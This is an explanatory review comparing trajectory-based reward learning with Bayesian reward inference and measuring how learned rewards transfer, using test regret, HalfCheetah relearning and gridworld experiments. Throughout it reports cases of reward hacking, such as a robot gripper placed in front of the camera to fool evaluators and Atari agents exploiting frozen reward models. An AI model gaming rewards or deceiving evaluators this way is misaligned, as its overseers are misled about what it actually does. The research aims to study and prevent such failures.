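# Do Learned Reward Functions Work in New Environments? Trajectory-Based Reward Learning and Reward Inference Compared

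## Learned rewards, new environments and regret

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers the goal an artificial agent should pursue from people's judgements or behaviour. The program expresses this goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent does, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Training or planning then produces an agent that collects as much reward as it can. Researchers have taught simulated robots and game-playing programs this way, and AI companies fine-tune large language models with a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

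A learned reward can work well in the environment where people gave their judgements and still fail in others. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a user who likes state A best, then B, then C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. When the agent can reach A, it goes there, as the user wants. When it cannot, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

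Two approaches to reward learning deal with this risk differently. Trajectory-based reward learning fits a reward model to people's judgements of recorded behaviour and scales to complicated environments. Reward inference treats people's choices as evidence about what they want, and is meant to recover a reward that holds in new environments.

### Environments, policies and returns

An environment consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, its starting conditions, and the dynamics. The dynamics determine which state follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state, or the probability of each possible next state if chance is involved. The reward function is separate from the environment and assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′.

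A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and a short piece of a trajectory is a segment or clip. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The same reward function can have different optimal policies in different environments. For example, a robot rewarded for reaching the kitchen may need to turn left in one house and right in another.

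### Why learn a reward instead of writing one

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how an engineer would write a reward function for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task tends to produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people want.

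Designing a reward by hand is difficult even for a modest task. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes cars merging at a motorway junction, with a reward of +1 for any action that brings their speeds closer together and −1 for any action that does the reverse. This reward covers one part of a safe merge but omits the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each new term needs a weight that someone has to find by trial and error. Agents also exploit mistakes in the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that leave a game early to avoid its negative rewards.

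Imitation learning needs no reward function because it fits a policy directly to recordings of someone doing the task. But someone must be able to do the task, and Christiano and colleagues point out that people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. Even so, they can often recognise a good movement.

The other objection to copying concerns new environments. A policy fits the dynamics under which the demonstrator acted, and Arora and Doshi note that even a change in how noisy the transitions are can make the policy useless. The reward function still applies, so the agent can use it to plan again. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the classic statement of this view, in which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But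 this argument is about the right reward function, and a learned one has the advantage only to the extent that the evidence behind it separated the right reward from wrong ones that fit equally well.

### Two approaches

In trajectory-based reward learning, people judge trajectories, usually by watching two clips and picking the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, then learns to predict their judgments.

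Reward inference starts with a model of how a person who wants a given thing would choose in a given environment. The researcher uses this model to infer the true reward, the reward function that expresses what the person wants, from the choices the person makes. The result is a posterior, which gives the probability that each candidate is the true reward, given the observed choices.

| | Trajectory-based reward learning | Reward inference |
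|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | Trajectories, most often two clips side by side | Anything that involves a choice: clips, demonstrations, corrections, even reward functions |
| What the method fits | One reward model that predicts the judgements | Probabilities over true rewards, by way of a model of how choices arise |
| Uncertainty | Training usually ends with a single reward | The posterior carries it into planning |

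The word "preference" does not distinguish the two columns. In much of the literature, "preference-based" means that people compare trajectories. For example, in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) fitted a small neural network to 350 human comparisons of clips from an off-road driving simulator. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term in the same way and treats the method as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also includes preferences between single actions and between states, but names trajectory preferences as the most common kind. The term also overlaps with RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that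 Christiano and colleagues called their own method preference-based, while later authors cite it as a founding work of RLHF.

Reward inference can also use comparisons. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use them as one of four kinds of evidence, and model how people compare with the same formula as trajectory-based reward learning. The two approaches differ in how they infer the reward, and in whether that inference takes the environment into account.

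### From comparisons to a reward model

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R̂(x) for the sum of the learned rewards along clip x. The probability that a person prefers clip x to clip y is then

P(x ≻ y) = exp R̂(x) / (exp R̂(x) + exp R̂(y))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two sums. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one will beat the other.

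Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. If the model assigned 0.88 to the clip the person picked, the loss is about 0.13. If the person had picked the other clip, the loss would be about 2.13, and the training step would raise that clip's summed reward and lower the first clip's.

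Individual steps are never labeled, so different step rewards can fit the same data. If a three-step clip should total 6, the model can assign 2 to each step or all 6 to the last, and both fit that clip equally well. Nayak and colleagues note this ambiguity in their own comparisons and narrow the choice by penalizing large or quickly changing rewards. The ambiguity can cause problems in a new environment. Suppose every clip in which a robot passes a certain doorway also shows it reaching the table beyond. The model may assign some of the table's reward to the doorway, and in a building where the doorway leads nowhere, the robot would then go to the doorway and stay there.

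### From choices to a posterior

Reward inference rests on Bayes' rule. For a candidate true reward R and an observed choice c,

P(R | c) = P(c | R) P(R) / Σ P(c | R′) P(R′)

where the sum runs over all candidates R′. P(R) is the prior, the probability of the candidate before the choice. The remaining ingredient is P(c | R), the chance that a person whose true reward is R would choose c. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one recipe for many kinds of human behaviour. List the options the person could have chosen, map each option to the trajectory it stands for, and make the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × return of its trajectory). The number β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. With two clips as the options and β = 1, the recipe reduces to Bradley–Terry.

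In a numerical version of the three-state example, one candidate reward function values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, and the other values them at 10, 0 and 6. The two have equal prior probabilities, and β = 0.5. A person picks a trajectory that ends in A over one that ends in B, then picks A again over C. The first candidate gives these choices probabilities of 0.88 and 0.993, and the second gives 0.993 and 0.88. The products are the same, so each candidate's posterior probability stays at one half. If the person then picks B over C, the first candidate's posterior probability rises to 0.95.

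After the two uninformative choices, a method that returns a single best-fitting reward must return one of the candidates or something between them, and its output doesn't show that the order of B and C was a guess. The posterior does show this, but how much that helps depends on how the agent uses it. Agents usually maximise expected return under the posterior, which, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes, amounts to planning with the average reward. Here B and C would both average 3, so the agent would choose between them at random unless it had been built to ask or to be careful.

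The environment affects reward inference through the list of options the person chose from. In a comparison, the list contains only the two clips, while in a demonstration it contains every trajectory the person could have produced in that environment. Walking around a rug is therefore evidence that the person wanted to spare it if the direct route was open, but little evidence of this if a sofa blocked that route. A method that fits rewards to behaviour and ignores the sofa will wrongly infer that the person wanted to spare the rug.

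The two approaches overlap more in practice than the table suggests. Jeon and colleagues note that the exact calculation is often intractable and that many researchers compute only the reward that makes the observed choices most probable, sometimes as the weights of a neural network. A reward model trained on clips can therefore be seen as the same inference without the prior and the posterior. Some work on reward inference, such as Larian and colleagues', also ends with a single reward. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and used their disagreement to choose which clips to show people, which roughly tracks uncertainty during training.

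### Differences that do no harm

Two reward functions can look very different and still make the same behaviour optimal everywhere. For example, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. A less obvious example is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

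The proof is short. Along a trajectory from s₀ to s_T, each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, so the extra terms add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As the trajectory gets longer, the first term goes to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The rest depends only on the starting state. Every trajectory from that state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. The argument doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the result holds in any environment with the same states, actions and discount.

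If an agent gets a bonus for each step towards a goal but no penalty for steps away from it, it can earn reward forever by pacing back and forth. Under potential shaping, stepping back cancels the bonus for stepping forward, up to the discount. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of addition to the reward can change which policy is optimal.

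Shaping rewards with a potential function Φ is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies only under certain conditions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) restates these as an infinite horizon or an absorbing state, one that the agent never leaves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also requires, in its definition, that Φ be zero wherever an episode ends. A flat bonus of 1 per step breaks this rule in a maze with an exit, and the agent can then collect more reward by staying inside.

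So a learned reward that differs from the true one only by scale and potential shaping is as good as the true one, even though comparing their values one by one would suggest an error. Swapping the values of B and C is a real error because, from the same starting state, it raises the return of one destination and lowers that of another, which shaping cannot do.

### Test regret

Rewards are hard to compare directly, so Arora and Doshi recommend comparing what the resulting policies achieve under the true reward. They explain that counting the states in which the policies disagree is misleading, because a single wrong action can ruin a task while many disagreements may do no harm. Test regret compares policies by their true reward in environments not used for learning.

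Let J_M(π) be the expected true return of policy π in test environment M. Let π*_M be the best policy there under the true reward, and π̂_M the policy that is optimal there for the learned reward. Then

regret(M) = J_M(π*_M) − J_M(π̂_M)

The agent plans afresh in each test environment, so what it carries over is the reward and not the old policy. Regret cannot be negative, because no policy beats the best one. For test environments M₁ to M_N there are two common summaries:

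mean regret = (1/N) × [regret(M₁) + … + regret(M_N)]

worst-case regret = the largest of regret(M₁), …, regret(M_N)

In the earlier three-state example, the true values are A = 10, B = 6 and C = 0, and the learned values are A = 10, B = 0 and C = 6. The agent can reach all three states in training, so it goes to A, as the best policy does, and its regret is 0. If A is unreachable in three of ten test environments, the best policy goes to B in those three and earns 6, while the agent goes to C and earns 0, so its regret is 6 in each. In the other seven, its regret is 0. The mean regret is therefore 3 × 6 / 10 = 1.8, and the worst-case regret is 6.

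The mean depends on how often the bad case occurs. If A were missing in one environment out of a thousand, the mean would drop to 0.006, but the worst case would still be 6. Whether 0.006 is reassuring depends on what happens in state C.

Studies of reward inference mostly report mean regret across environments. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, made it their main measure, with an agent that plans using the average reward under the posterior. Larian and colleagues similarly average over held-out environments. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) calls the gap between optimal and achieved true reward, averaged over a large random set of environments, "test regret". *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a worst case instead. Given the current belief about the reward, it searches for the environment in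 which even a well-chosen policy would have the most regret, and collects the next demonstrations there.

Computing test regret requires knowing the true reward, which in practice means using a simulation where the researcher wrote it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) observes that exact knowledge of the true reward guarantees zero regret. Zero regret does not prove that the learned reward is the true one, though, and the PointMaze experiments show how a change of environment can expose a faulty reward that had scored well.

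### Three ways an environment can be new

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, use the example of a cake-baking robot to show what transfer adds to reward learning. If the robot will only ever bake in the kitchen where someone taught it, it only needs to behave correctly there, so any two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen are interchangeable. A second kitchen may offer options that the first did not, and the same two rewards can then lead to different behaviour, depending on what has changed.

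In a new layout or starting state, the agent meets familiar things in new positions and has to make trade-offs that did not arise in training. Suppose that each step has a penalty of 1 and that walking around a patch of mud takes one extra step in training. An agent that walks around the mud might have learned a mud penalty of 2 or 20, since both lead to the same behaviour. In a test layout, the detour takes ten extra steps. If the true mud penalty is 2, the agent should cross the mud, but an agent that learned 20 takes the detour, for a regret of 8. More optimal routes from the first layout would not help, but a comparison between a muddy path and a much longer clean one would.

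When an environment has **new dynamics**, the same action has different effects, for example because the floor is slippery or one of the robot's legs has stopped working. Strictly speaking, moving a wall also changes the dynamics, because a step that used to succeed now fails, but it doesn't change how the agent itself moves. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the training data, such as demonstrations, depend on the reward only through its average over each action's possible outcomes, then the learned reward could have any average wherever the dynamics have changed. Suppose a jump lands on a ledge or on the ground with equal probability, and the true reward is 0 either way. A learned reward of +100 for the ledge and −100 for the ground also averages 0, so it leads to the same choices. If stickier shoes make the agent land on the ledge nine times in ten, the average becomes +80 and the agent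 will keep jumping, even though the true reward is still 0.

Comparisons of clips do better in this respect, because a person can be asked to compare a clip that ends on the ledge with one that ends on the ground. Skalse and colleagues found that unlimited comparisons of clips of every length, with human errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, determine the reward of every transition that is possible in training. They do not determine the rewards of transitions that were impossible in training, which new dynamics may allow. Real data sets are finite and human errors do not follow the formula exactly, so this result is an upper limit on what comparisons could achieve and does not guarantee that any particular reward model will reach it. Reward inference still has no automatic advantage, because careful reasoning about demonstrations cannot recover a distinction that the demonstrations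 never contained.

Many studies describe the reward as a weighted sum of features such as distance, price or time spent on grass. If a feature is zero in every training trajectory, its weight never affects the reward, so no comparison or demonstration from that environment can help estimate it. A neural network will still output a reward when the feature finally appears, but that output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Bayesian inference over the weights leaves this weight as uncertain as it was under the prior. An agent can use this uncertainty to act cautiously, for instance by avoiding terrain its designer never considered. The Lavaland experiments apply this idea by treating the written reward as evidence about the intended reward.

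## Comparing video clips in Atari games and simulated robots

A reward made of weighted features requires someone to choose the features, which is hard when the agent sees only the pixels of a video game. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, avoided this step by fitting neural networks to people's comparisons of short clips. Other researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons, but in small discrete problems or with simulated machines that had four degrees of freedom. The 2017 agents played Atari games from the screen image and controlled simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. A lot of later work builds on this method, including the large reward models now used to help train language models and robots.

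### The training loop

The agent starts by acting at random. It learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, except that its rewards come from the reward model instead of the environment. While it trains, a program takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from its trajectories and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip in each pair. The reward model trains on these choices, the agent trains on the updated reward, and the next clips come from the agent's changed behaviour. These steps run in parallel, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the person.

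The person can also declare a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.

The team trained the reward model on the Bradley–Terry loss but assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Suppose the model scores one clip 10 points higher and the person picks the other. The standard loss would be 10, and this one mistake would strongly affect the model. With the team's assumption, the probability of the person's choice cannot fall below 0.05, so the loss is about 3.

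The team trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and used the average of their outputs as the agent's reward. To decide which pairs to show, the program sampled about ten candidate pairs for each one it showed and chose those on which the three models' predictions differed most. If the models give the left clip a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning, the person's answer will be evidence against at least one of them. If all three give it a 0.5 chance, the clips may be equally good, and the program passes over the pair. Christiano and colleagues called this rule a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) continued the work on games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They found no benefit from the rule and went back to random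 pairs.

People are asked for comparisons most often at the start of training. In the Atari games, they compared 500 pairs of clips from the untrained agent, and the rate of comparisons then fell to roughly half after 5 million frames. The early comparisons give the reward model a decent start, but it also needs new ones later because a better agent gets to parts of the game that the untrained agent never reached.

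The team also removed cues that could reveal the goal to the agent without the person's input. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. The usual robot simulators end an episode when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling matters. The team removed these endings and added a penalty to the true reward instead, so the agent could learn about falling only through the comparisons.

### Results against the true reward

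The main tests covered seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged "hopper" or a four-legged "ant" move to the right. Each task already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to score it. This let them compare an agent that learned from a person's answers with one that trained directly on the true reward. In other runs, they replaced the person with a program that always picked the clip with more true reward.

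With 700 comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as simulated ones, except on the ant task, where they were clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the robots did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward.

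The Atari games were harder, and people made 5,500 comparisons for each. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q\*bert they came close too, but learned more slowly. On Breakout and Space Invaders they improved a good deal but never matched it. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did about as well as those trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse. On Q\*bert, though, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

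In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human answers did better than one trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so the game's own score gives it little to learn from. People favoured clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, so the agent learned to overtake in stages.

Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while each result with simulated answers is an average of three or five runs. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the human answers. Small differences between the human and simulated results are therefore weak evidence that one kind of answer works better. Still, a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons can replace a reward function on most of the fifteen tasks.

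### Teaching a backflip

Tasks with a known reward function are useful for scoring the method, but it is meant for tasks without one. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach the hopper to do backflips. It learned to flip, land upright and flip again. With 800 comparisons, they taught a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, they taught an Enduro driver to stay level with other cars. It did so for much of the episode but had trouble when the background changed.

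OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, compares the backflip with one trained on a hand-written reward. The researchers spent two hours writing a formula that combined the hopper's rotation, height and joint speeds. The formula produced a backflip, but it was less elegant than the one the agent learned from an hour of human choices between clips. That agent also needed about 70 hours of practice, which the simulator ran much faster than real time.

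These successes depend on what the person can see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

### Why the method scales

A neural network can take raw observations as input, so nobody has to list the relevant features in advance. In the Atari games, the reward model received the last four frames as small greyscale images. The same network worked for all seven games and would also have worked for goals unrelated to the score, as the Enduro driver showed.

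The method also needs no model of the environment's dynamics, because the agent learns by trial and error and the person judges what happened. Earlier work on comparing trajectories assumed that researchers could set the system to any state, so that both clips began in the same state. Christiano and colleagues let the clips begin wherever the agent was and told people to ignore how it had got there.

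Fitting a reward to comparisons doesn't require planning either. The program only has to run the reward model on each step of the two clips. An Atari clip has 25 steps, so one comparison takes 50 evaluations of a small network, however complicated the game is. Learning from demonstrations usually requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward, because the person could have done so many other things.

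The people comparing the clips don't need to be experts. The contractors got a one- or two-sentence description of the task and, for Atari, the advice to play the game for five minutes first. Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen". Each answer took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Because the two costs were so close, they saw little to gain from cutting the number of comparisons much further.

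The team found that people needed a while to understand even a brief clip, so they chose the shortest length at which answer time increased linearly with clip length. On the robot tasks, people would have had to compare many more single frames than clips to get the same result.

Finally, people compare clips of what the agent is currently doing. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, about half of one percent of that. Such a small sample is enough partly because the clips change as the agent's behavior changes. When a hopper is learning to flip, for example, a person judges its half-finished flips rather than the many other things a hopper could do.

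### How following the agent makes the reward local

The comparisons constrain the reward model in situations the agent has visited, and the training procedure favours recent ones. In the Atari runs, the reward model trained on only the most recent 3,000 comparisons. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, the procedure had dropped the first 2,500, including all those that showed the untrained agent. This lets the model adapt to the agent's current behaviour, but nothing then constrains its outputs in situations the agent no longer visits.

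Later work shows the trade-off more clearly. PEBBLE, a popular successor to the 2017 method, stores the agent's past behaviour and draws clips from the whole store. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested PEBBLE on a simple task in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal. Both random choice and ensemble disagreement mostly picked clips from places where the agent no longer went. When Hu and colleagues limited the questions to recent trajectories, the agent learned better from the same number of answers. On simulated walking tasks, performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole store. They suggest that the wider questions may well improve the reward model over the full range of states, but that this does little for the agent in training. Accuracy over the full range might matter most, though,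 for an agent in another environment.

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons needed in another way that relies on the training environment. They trained a network on all of the agent's experience to predict what each action will lead to, and the reward model builds on what the network learned. On one walking task, an agent trained with 50 comparisons achieved 66% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE reached 21% with 50 comparisons and 74% with 500. If the dynamics change, however, the network's predictions will be wrong, and a reward based on them may be wrong too.

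Even the learned reward's occasional advantage over the true one may not carry over to new environments. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the advantage arises because the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that high reward typically follows. This makes learning easier, since the agent gets some reward before it reaches the goal. But what typically follows a behaviour depends on the environment, and the extra reward is not guaranteed to be potential shaping, which would be harmless. It can do harm even in the training environment. Ibarz and colleagues found that people tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. The resulting rewards contained "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating something useless.

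### What happened when the questions stopped early

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. In one experiment, they asked all their questions at the beginning of training, and the agents did badly. In Pong, for example, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

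Pong gives one point for getting the ball past the opponent and takes one away for missing it. An untrained player misses constantly and almost never scores, so early clips probably show plenty of misses but very few points scored. Suppose the reward model learns −1 for a miss and 0 for everything else. An endless rally and a 21–0 win would then both have a return of 0, even though the game itself scores the win at 21, so training would not favor winning over rallying.

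*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gives a slightly different explanation. As the agent keeps exploring, the reward model has to guess the reward in situations on which nobody has given feedback. If a guess is too high, the agent learns to seek out that situation. The two explanations are compatible, since a reward model can both miss part of the true reward and overrate unfamiliar situations.

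The game, the opponent and the dynamics stayed the same after the questions stopped. Only the agent's behaviour changed, and that was enough to take it into situations its learned reward did not cover. A new environment can cause the same problem more abruptly, because the agent may face unfamiliar states from its first step.

### The missing test of transfer

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works when people can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it, learns from non-experts, scales to large problems, and needs little of people's time. None of these aims concerns new environments, and they tested each agent only in the environment where it had trained. A score close to that of an agent trained on the true reward therefore shows low regret in that environment but leaves test regret unknown.

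This was normal for the field. The essay *What is narrow value learning?* uses the term "narrow value learning" for methods that aim at good behaviour in one domain without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances, and it includes nearly all work on learning from preferences in this category.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) ran a small test of transfer in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their agent moves around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. It starts in the lower left during training and in the upper right during the test, with the same dynamics and true reward. In one baseline, adapted from the 2017 loop, the agent follows its current learned reward, and a simulated user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing clips.

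Because the goal is close to the training start, the agent rarely goes near the trap, and the reward model never learns that the trap is bad. In the test, the baseline agents never succeeded and got caught in the trap about 75% of the time. In Reddy and colleagues' method, the user gives feedback on imagined trajectories that can pass through any part of the square. Its reward model learned that the trap is bad without a single visit, and its agent avoided the trap.

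Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that an agent's own behaviour would miss the trap, which means the 75% figure can't tell us how often such failures occur elsewhere. But changing only the starting corner was enough to cause the failures, even though the agent moved as before and the user wanted the same thing.

### When a local reward may be enough

The lack of a transfer test matters less if people can keep comparing clips after deployment. New clips then show the situations the agent encounters, and the reward model learns about them as it did during training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for this approach, argues more generally that continuing feedback alongside training lets the reward model adapt to the states the agent visits and people correct the agent when it finds a loophole.

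Ibarz and colleagues have the best evidence that continued human feedback can correct a learned reward. In three of their nine Atari games, new agents trained on a frozen reward model found ways to increase the predicted reward while their true score collapsed. When people kept comparing clips during training, similar exploits could still appear, but they did not persist because people could correct them once they showed up in the clips. These experiments took place in the training environment, but the same correction should work in new environments as long as people keep comparing clips.

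Continuing to collect comparisons could also take little human time. If a robot needed another 700 for each new building, someone would spend an hour providing them. The robot's practice could take longer. The backflip took 70 hours of practice, and a physical robot cannot run faster than real time, although one that already knows most of its job should need less practice than one that starts from nothing.

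A harder problem is that people can give this kind of feedback only after they see the bad behaviour. That is fine in a game that can be restarted, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives examples where it is not, such as an assistant that sends an email it should never have written or a robot that injures someone nearby. To prevent these, the reward must already be right about states the agent has never visited, and a local reward does not guarantee that.

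Continued feedback also lets the agent keep influencing its own reward. Evaluators approved of the gripper in front of the camera because its behaviour changed what they saw. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) analyses the general problem mathematically and calls a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's actions cannot, on average, push it towards a reward that is easier for the agent to earn. The 2017 loop does not guarantee this, so it depends on people noticing when a clip is misleading.

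In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out that if an agent will always stay in its training environment, its owner can keep the trained policy and discard the reward model. In their view, a method that is useful only in this case learns a policy and uses the reward as a training aid, whereas a true reward function should also be able to train a second agent from scratch.

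## HalfCheetah: learned rewards that fail to train a second agent

Relearning means freezing a learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. This is the easiest test of transfer because only the agent changes, while the environment and task stay the same. A reward that fails it is unlikely to do better in an environment with a different layout.

Relearning also comes closer to measuring regret than the first agent's score does. Regret depends on the optimal policy for the finished reward, but the first agent trained mostly on earlier versions of that reward. McKinney and colleagues call the first agent the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips, and the new agent the relearner. They found that a sampler can perform better and still produce a worse reward function.

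### More practice for the sampler, worse relearners

HalfCheetah is the simulated two-legged robot that Christiano and colleagues taught to move on one leg. McKinney and colleagues used its ordinary task, in which the true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A program compared pairs of 50-step clips, sampling each preference from the Bradley–Terry model applied to the true reward. Each run used 2,000 comparisons, divided equally among 50 rounds.

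The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps (1 million to 8 million in total), while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each finished reward, giving 50 relearners. The relearners used the same learning algorithm and settings as the samplers.

Samplers with larger budgets earned more true reward, but relearners trained on their learned rewards earned less than those trained on rewards from smaller budgets. Choosing a reward by its sampler's score would therefore have meant choosing one that trains a worse relearner.

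McKinney and colleagues examined the clips to find the reason. In an example run with the 8-million-step budget, the clips were concentrated at high true reward, while in one with the 1-million-step budget they covered the range much more evenly. A sampler that practises for 160,000 steps before each round probably runs well after a few rounds, so most of the remaining comparisons are between two good runs. Such comparisons show what makes a fast run faster, but they are little help in deciding whether a slow crawl is better than thrashing on the spot, which is the kind of distinction a new agent needs first. They hypothesise that the reward model overfits to the high-reward region and gives a randomly initialised agent poor guidance.

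A theoretical result about language models makes this more plausible. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same reward to all of the starting policy's outputs, training raises the true reward slowly, however accurate the reward model is. The same reward model can give clearly different rewards to one policy's outputs but nearly identical rewards to another's, so different starting policies need different reward models. A HalfCheetah reward fitted mostly to fast runs may suit an agent that already runs but give nearly the same reward to everything a non-running agent does.

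The hypothesis fits the data, but McKinney and colleagues did not test it separately, for instance by adding low-reward clips to the high-budget runs. They also looked for the budget effect in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent earns 10 for reaching one corner, but did not find it. More training helped both the sampler and the relearner at first, then made little difference. After 400,000 steps, the learned reward moved away from the true one, according to a distance measure that ignores scale and potential shaping, but the relearners did no worse. The team suggests that the environment is too small for a gradual decline, because either the sampler finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round, so the relearner can only match it, or it explores too little and reward learning fails.

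### Spurious rewards in the other room

Relearning fails in a different way in a second grid environment, "stay inside". A wall with a gap two cells wide divides the 20 by 20 grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. Samplers stay inside, so few clips show the outside room, and the comparisons hardly constrain the learned reward there.

When the reward model was a single neural network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The network had assigned some cells outside the room a higher reward than any cell inside, so an agent optimising that reward leaves the room to collect it. McKinney and colleagues call these spurious values "reward delusions". The researchers computed a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly, so the relearners did not have to find the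 delusions by chance.

The team then averaged the outputs of five networks, as Christiano and colleagues had done with three. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' scores hardly changed, so anyone looking only at those would have missed the improvement.

A rough calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose the true reward inside is 10 and a network's outputs for 200 unseen cells scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The highest output will typically be about 14, so the agent goes outside. If five networks make independent errors, the standard deviation of their average is 5/√5, or about 2.2, and the highest average is typically about 6. The agent then stays inside, even though the ensemble has learned nothing more about the outside room.

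This depends on the errors being independent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error of J models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.6, the highest value in the example would be about 11 for five networks. Adding more networks could never bring it below 10.6, because the shared part of the error doesn't average out. Comparing the networks' scores doesn't reveal that part either, because if every score for a cell is too high by the same amount, the scores don't differ. Afrin and Shihab prove that identifying such shared errors requires evidence or assumptions beyond the models' scores. They also cite earlier work on language models in which ensembles often reduced the exploitation of reward models, but errors common to all members remained.

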